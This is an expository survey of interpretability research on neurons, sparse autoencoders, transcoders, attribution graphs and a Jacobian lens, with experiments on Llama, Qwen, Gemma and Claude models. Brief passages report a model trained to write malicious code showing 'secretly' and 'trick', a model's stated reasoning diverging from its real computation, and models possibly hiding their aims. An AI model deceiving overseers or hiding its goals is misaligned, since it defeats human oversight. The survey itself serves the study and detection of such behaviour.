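Researchers usually study a neuron by running the model on a large body of text and collecting the passages that activate it most. They can also study its output, most simply by multiplying its vector of output weights, w, by the model's output matrix. The result shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely if no later layer changes its contribution.

The texts that activate a neuron can suggest a different role than its output does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which activates in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two texts look unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both. Its activations are negative in these cases, so the vector to examine is −w, the negative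 of its output weight vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

A neuron's label is a guess until someone tests it. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the labeling and the testing for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given the explanation but not the activations, it predicted the activations token by token. The explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

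Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general. Suppose its activations for the words "The Titanic sank on its first voyage" are 0, 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2. The explanation "the Titanic" might give the predictions 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between predictions and activations is 0.97, even though the explanation misses both weak activations. In "The ferry sank on its first voyage", only weak activations remain, and the same explanation predicts none of them. Its score therefore depends on which passages the test includes.

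### The neuron for cats and cars

Doubts about reading single neurons go back to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google researchers built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that one of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced the neuron and the theory of superposition to a wider audience. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation about what makes neurons respond, and that superposition is only one possible cause of it.

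Neurons in language models looked even harder to read. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, 1.7% of neurons had explanations that scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages chosen for high activations. On random passages alone, the figure was 0.2%.

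Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that describe activations using a longer list of features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) supported this approach by applying it to the original image model. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features.

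### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 withdraws much of the interpretation he had helped to establish. When he looked again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55, he concluded within seconds that it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarifies that it does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. (Cat legs, which the 2020 paper also listed, are a less obvious fit.)

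He also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature across those neurons, later neurons should recover it from their combination, but he found none that do.

His own explanation for most apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects, and then to inputs related to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call the combination arbitrary, although each step was reasonable. In another case, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, a neuron responded to "pr", to Base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and to Bengali.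 Decoding the Base64 and translating the Bengali turned up "pr" again.

Cammarata agrees that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but he blames its architecture. After he retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. If this result holds up, it's probably his best evidence against superposition in this model, because superposition should be more common in networks with fewer neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the 1,000 or so categories of an image classifier.

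A common theme found afterwards is weaker evidence, because many lists of unrelated things have something in common if one looks long enough. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, illustrates such a theme with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The label "made in Italy" would become convincing only if it correctly predicted that the neuron would respond to untested Italian products and not to similar products from elsewhere. The V shape has some support of this kind, since the neuron it describes responds to fox faces but not to a dobermann's.

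### From 1.7% to 90%

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on two estimates. The Hindustan Times reports that he studied a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with the help of current AI tools and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

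It is tempting to read these figures as progress from 1.7% to 90%, but they answer different questions.

| | Model | What a neuron or pole had to do to count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | have an explanation that predicts its activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | have one main meaning, in the judgement of Cammarata and his tools | about 70% |
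| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | have one main job at one pole, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

Both figures for GPT-2 XL describe the same model, so the difference can't come from a change in the model studied. It is also too large to be chance, since a sample of 500 neurons has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That leaves a mixture of better tools and a more lenient criterion. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages counts as having one main meaning, but it could fail a test that requires predicting its weak activations. Repeating the 2023 test with current models on the same 500 neurons would show how much of the increase comes from better explanations.

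Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". Counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples. He says tools can also make a neuron look more like an arbitrary mixture than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things partly because it detects that "boat" is about to follow, and the tool covered only earlier words.

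Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the criterion is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Mowshowitz considers the work a real advance but warns that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

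### Testing the descriptions

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and replaces the question of whether a neuron has one meaning with three questions that are easier to answer by measurement.

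For each token, they first kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which is modest but not negligible. The same percentage increase would raise the loss of Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model from 2.71 to 2.79, a level that model had reached after between 27% and 82% of its training computation. The average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities, as it did in pruned models.

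Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions a neuron has. For individual activations of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later ones it affected, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

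AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a model that had read the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because few random passages are about anything close to Colorado, and it would be harder to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

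Simulation is a more demanding test of a neuron's description. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and if the description is good, replacing the neuron's activations with ones simulated from it should undo the damage. At high activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that was repairable in this test. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

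These are much better tests than asking whether a set of passages seems to have a common theme. They show that short descriptions can predict the strong activations (roughly the top and bottom 3%) of many neurons. The descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. Tigges and colleagues argue that this matters little because weak activations have less effect on the output, and the ablation result supports this argument on average.

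### More neurons in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a group of pseudonymous researchers, extended the ablation test to 23 open models. The group measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high.

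| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse if the count includes the neurons of an expert that processes every token, which they had left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

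The router sorts tokens before an expert's neurons receive them, so a neuron in an expert that gets mostly place names will seem to specialize in place names. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

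The post's title claims more than these measurements support, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if every one of them had a clear meaning. The group says it will test Cammarata's figure of 90% separately, but it did not publish that result with this first part. The counts do show how much an explanation of a single token would have to include. If 2 to 4% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, about 6,000 to 11,000 of the neurons needed for one token would have no explanation.

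### Fixed outputs

Shone and Dunlap, in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoid part of the dispute about unrelated inputs by asking what a neuron adds to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Polysemanticity in the usual sense, responding to unrelated inputs, could still be much more common. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects but counts as having one output.

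They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which makes neurons easier to compare across the network. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. This helps explain why facts are hard to edit even when a model's neurons have sensible labels.

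A neuron's label can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as methods that need training.

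### Naming neurons and explaining what they compute

Even if every neuron were labeled correctly, explaining what a network computes would also require the weights that connect the neurons to each other and to the output. In the exclusive-or network, one neuron counts the inputs that are present and the other responds only when both are. If the second neuron's outgoing weight changed from −2 to 0, both labels would still be correct, but the network would add its inputs instead of computing exclusive or.

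Nanda's doubts about a complete picture concern this gap. He argues that understanding a model requires explaining how neurons form circuits. In a deliberately absurd example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's label would reveal the plan.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote in an essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% must measure different kinds of understanding.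 Cammarata counts poles with a recognizable job, and a neuron can have a recognizable job even if nobody can calculate how the model will use it.

Cammarata expects circuits to become easier to explain as researchers label more neurons, because each labelled neuron limits the possible explanations of its neighbours. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

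Independent evidence supports using neurons as a starting point for circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues used derivatives to estimate how much each neuron affects an answer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a problem like choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, which require training another network.

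They also examined questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. To get from Dallas to Austin, for instance, a model can first identify Texas. Small groups of neurons represented individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is more informative than a list of labels because it connects neurons to a step in a calculation and tests that connection. But 100 neurons can control an answer without performing the whole calculation, and the model still needed the rest of its weights.

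Learned features may still add to what single neurons show. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. These features read from and write to almost the same directions as the neurons they copy, and they activate on the same inputs. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the model's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features. The remaining features represented many other recognizable concepts, but they varied with the random starting point of the transcoder's training and did not match how the original MLP responds to small changes in its input.

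## Tracing how large models produce particular answers

Anthropic's interpretability team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model the company released in October 2024, gets from a question to its answer. The team replaced the model's MLP layers with networks whose parts are easier to label, and calculated how those parts influence one another on a given prompt.

### Rewriting activations as features

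A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns an activation vector x into a much longer list a, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc·x + b),  x′ = W_dec·a

Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x′‖² plus a penalty for nonzero entries of a. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction.

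The pentagon network from the toy experiments on superposition illustrates what the autoencoder should achieve. When only feature 1 occurs, the network's two hidden numbers are (1, 0), and their inner products with the five feature directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the autoencoder replaces every value below 0.5 with zero, the list becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the remaining 1 by the first feature's direction gives back (1, 0).

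An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP produced them. A transcoder has the same design and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to reproduce the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

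MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ Σ W_dec(k→ℓ)·a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Their largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. Their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model has 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

Such errors add up from layer to layer. With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure doesn't cover the easiest predictions.

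### Building an attribution graph

For a single prompt, the researchers can make the replacement exact. They run the original model and record its attention shares, the factors by which normalization rescales each vector, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's output. They then hold these fixed.

This makes every direct connection between two features linear, and an attribution graph shows these connections. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the recorded differences (called error nodes) and the most likely outputs. The edge from a feature s to a feature t has the size

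edge = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the combined strength of all direct paths from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The edges that lead into t add up to the number that t compares with its threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a feature for Texas, 1.8 from one for capitals and 0.7 from error nodes. The total is 4.5, and nobody can interpret the source of 16% of it.

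The replacement model always gives the same output as the original on this prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features work like the real model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a curve's tangent, which matches the curve exactly at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. A better test is to change some activations in both models and compare the effects. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

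Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

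### Why a graph describes one prompt

The number w depends on the attention shares, which differ from text to text. The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how the induction head finds the token that followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the graph leads back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

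Different prompts also activate different features, even when the answer is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages seemed to share, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

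Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, but features for a familiar name suppress them. A graph of a normal answer omits these inactive features because it includes only active ones.

The transcoder may also misrepresent the model's computation. Suppose a model activates features A, B and C one after the other in three layers. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single feature in the first layer that adds the contributions of all three. This incurs a smaller penalty because fewer features are active, but the graph then shows one step where the model takes three. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this effect in a toy model with a known mechanism and reports preliminary signs of it in language models. Parameter decomposition with VPD has an advantage here because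 it can only combine weights that the original network could have had.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition suits the method because researchers can try all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record exactly when each feature is active. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph contains an approximate path and an exact one that run side by side. In simplified form, they are

| | Property of a number | Combination | Property of the sum |
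|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate path | near 57 | near 36 plus near 60 | near 92 |
| Exact path | ends in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together are enough for the answer.

The middle column is necessary because a single feature can't recognize a sum directly. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a number that depends on the first input plus a number that depends on the second. The values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that is active for both sums that equal 5 must also be active for at least one of the other two. A network without a nonlinearity can't compute exclusive or for the same reason. Haiku gets around this limit with features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and combines several of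 them in later layers.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features' activations. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the exact path and left most of the approximate one intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The paths seem to be separate, though the features don't predict every digit.

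The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Because they had identified the entry on a different kind of prompt, this is good evidence that it takes part in addition generally.

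When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph contained the same approximate and exact features as before. The explanation probably differs from the computation because the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, while gradient descent separately produced its method of adding.

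Ameisen and colleagues cite other researchers who found that language models represent numbers partly as waves, which would fit the clock method known from modular addition. The two accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels, but features such as "the sum starts with 95" have no simple description as waves.

Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features before they had the full table of two-digit sums. For example, they labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 usually followed in the texts that activated it, but the feature responds specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The inputs that activate most features can't be listed as completely as two-digit sums, so similar mistakes elsewhere would be hard to notice.

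### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's. They had expected to find that the model improvises until the last word and then chooses one that rhymes, which it could do because a language model produces one token at a time.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" several words before either could appear. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the mid-line word "like", which sets up the comparison.

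The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Activating a feature for "green" also changed the last word, but only if they did so at the line break and not at a later token. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the word they had injected, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. (One of the lines printed as a success ends in "hare", so the count may have been slightly generous.)

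These experiments are convincing because they change whole lines in a predicted way, while the graph had only suggested a cause for one word. They are less informative about how common the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may have improvised. The account also starts with a feature that is already active at the line break and ends with the word it promotes, leaving out the attention matrices that carry the information from one to the other.

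### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask a chatbot. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in these.

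One cause of failure is the error nodes, which influence other nodes but whose own values the graph doesn't explain. In one graph of the 18-layer model, paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features carried 61% of the influence, and the rest started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the feature-only paths carried 37%. In another case, someone had disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out how the model had recognized the request.

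The interventions are also a coarser check than they may appear. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and choose the layers where the change has the largest effect. Their technique also holds activations before the chosen layer fixed, so some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output.

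### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph mixes the model's weights with the activations of one prompt. To learn about the weights alone, one can calculate how strongly a feature would affect another through the residual stream whenever it is active. This number is a virtual weight:

V = (output direction of s, summed over the layers in between) · (input direction of t)

The dot is an inner product. Virtual weights are the same for every text, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change them, so they avoid two of the problems with individual weights. A complete table of them would resemble a wiring diagram.

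This is difficult because features overlap. In the pentagon network, a later layer that uses feature 2 reads along that feature's direction, so the layer's virtual weight from feature 2 is 1. Its virtual weight from feature 1 is 0.31, but only because the two directions are 72 degrees apart. The task does not require this connection, which researchers call an interference weight, and a threshold may cancel its effect. With millions of features in one residual stream, nearly every feature has such connections to nearly every other.

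Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature of the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features that had nothing to do with games. The list became much more sensible when they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often both features are active together:

V · E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many texts. But this correction also hides real connections. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, and the product is zero however important the connection is.

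Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. Most connections between features active on two-digit sums made sense. For instance, features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5.

### Which virtual weights help

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference directly in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Since the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and a text up to 1,024 positions, there are 5,120 possible inputs, and the number of connections grows quickly:

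| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 21 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Feature to output | 17 million |
| Input to output, through four heads | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through four heads | 84 million |
| Input to input, for the attention scores of four heads | 105 million |
| Total | 331 million |

They judged each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one ablates it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to an output token, this is

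½ · w² · E[s²·p·(1 − p)]

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p the probability of the output token. A weight of 3 that promotes a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.000045 when s is 1. A weight of 1 that promotes a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is almost 1,800 times as much.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights by effectiveness, the one promoting "E" came second, after the one promoting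 "T".

The size of a virtual weight is thus sometimes misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the large weights are helpful. Another feature is active at line breaks, yet its virtual weight from the line-break token is small. Attention makes it respond to computer code, and strong negative weights from other kinds of white space keep it from responding to them. As with the −2 in the exclusive-or network, these negative weights make sense only together with the signal they cancel.

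Turner, Wu and Batson then removed the least effective virtual weights from the whole model. The loss, initially 3.38, rose by 0.01 when they removed 70% and by 0.07 when they removed 85%. Much of the table is therefore dispensable, but the remaining 15% is still 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. With only 1% left, about as many as the original parameters, the model performed much worse.

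A better way of choosing weights would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of all virtual weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, but 2.4% of 331 million is still 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters.

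Helpful virtual weights can outnumber the parameters because they are not independent. Each is computed from the same few matrices, and one number in the embedding of "IN" contributes to the connections from "IN" to all 4,096 outputs. Training can't adjust one of these connections without disturbing others, so a harmful weight such as the one for "utions" can remain after training. For the same reason, ablating a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any change in the real matrices.

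Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the list of tokens and features is the wrong starting point. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them. Expressing the rule that a new word follows the end of another then takes two million connections between individual tokens, but only one between a category of word endings and a category of word beginnings. They did not find such categories for their model, so reading a network from its virtual weights remains impractical even with a single layer, where the vocabulary labels most of the inputs and outputs.

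### Counting characters along a curve

Sometimes a group of features has a much simpler description. Many texts, such as old e-mails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model must track how many characters the line contains, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

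Researchers found ten features that respond to different ranges of the character count, for example 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which lie along a twisting curve. Each of the ten features marks a point on the curve. Two or three are active at a time, and together they indicate a position between their points.

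A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between 150 perpendicular directions and a straight line. Perpendicular directions would make all counts easy to distinguish but would take up much of the residual stream, while neighbouring counts on a straight line would be too similar.

To find out whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed these dimensions from the activations. The loss rose substantially only where a line break came next. In another test, they took a line of 42 characters and moved its activations along the curve to the average for some other count c:

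new activation = old activation + average for c − average for 42

Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

The study also explains part of what attention does, which attribution graphs leave out. The maximum line width lies on a separate curve from the character count. In some heads, the product of the query and key matrices rotates one curve relative to the other, so the attention score is highest when the width exceeds the count by a particular amount. If both curves were circles with 2 degrees per character, a head that rotates one by 10 degrees would respond most strongly with five characters left. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of how many characters are left.

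The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. It represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't.

This is one of the most complete accounts of a calculation in a commercial model, and it connects a behaviour to specific products of matrices. Gurnee and colleagues knew which quantities the task requires, but their first attempts, which didn't use an attribution graph, still made little progress because the researchers were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They describe the long lists of features as a "complexity tax" on the explanation, and they expect that concepts without an obvious scale will be much harder to describe as curves.

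### J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that averages over many prompts instead of explaining one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asks which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream h at position t affects the final residual stream at t and all later positions t′. They average the derivatives over positions and a thousand prompts:

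J = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) ]

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J, normalizes the result and applies the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It replaces all the later layers with the single matrix J. Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. For example, a direction that raises the score of "Paris" by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in another has an average effect of zero, while a direction that raises it by 1 in both has an average effect of 1.

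When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The paper uses the term "J-space" for the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. The J-space accounts for only a small part of what the model represents. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked it, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In other experiments, changing the J-space changed how the model performed such tasks. Once "France" is present in the J-space, the model can use it to find, for example, the country's capital, currency or continent. The word directions also interact with the weights of more components,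 both earlier and later in the model, than other directions do. This fits the idea that many parts of the model use them to exchange information.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, many combinations of words can describe the same activation, and the researchers' limit on the number of words is somewhat arbitrary. The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscientific theory of conscious access in humans, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't settle that question.

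The lens's main limitation for explaining the weights is that it compresses dozens of layers into an average. It can show that "France" is available for later steps, but not which matrices turn it into "Paris".

### Short answers and open-ended behaviour

These studies give detailed but partial accounts of how models compute a sum, name a capital, choose a rhyme and place a line break. Each account explains the choice of the next token in a case where the researchers could say in advance what a good answer requires. No comparable account exists yet for open-ended behaviour, such as giving advice over a long conversation.

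An attribution graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher needs one to two hours to understand the graph in broad terms. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, not counting the work of combining the graphs. Outside arithmetic, nobody can check a feature on every possible input, so the labels are also less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

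Some researchers have responded by narrowing their aims. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. The team recommended starting from a practical problem, measuring progress on tasks with a checkable result, and trying simple methods first. Earlier that year, it had found sparse autoencoders less useful for recognizing harmful requests than a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with weights learned from labelled examples.

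Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in his post about weight-sparse models. He argued that work towards full understanding was still making progress, as circuits were becoming simpler and more faithful. In his view, such understanding matters most when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, for example when it might be hiding its aims.

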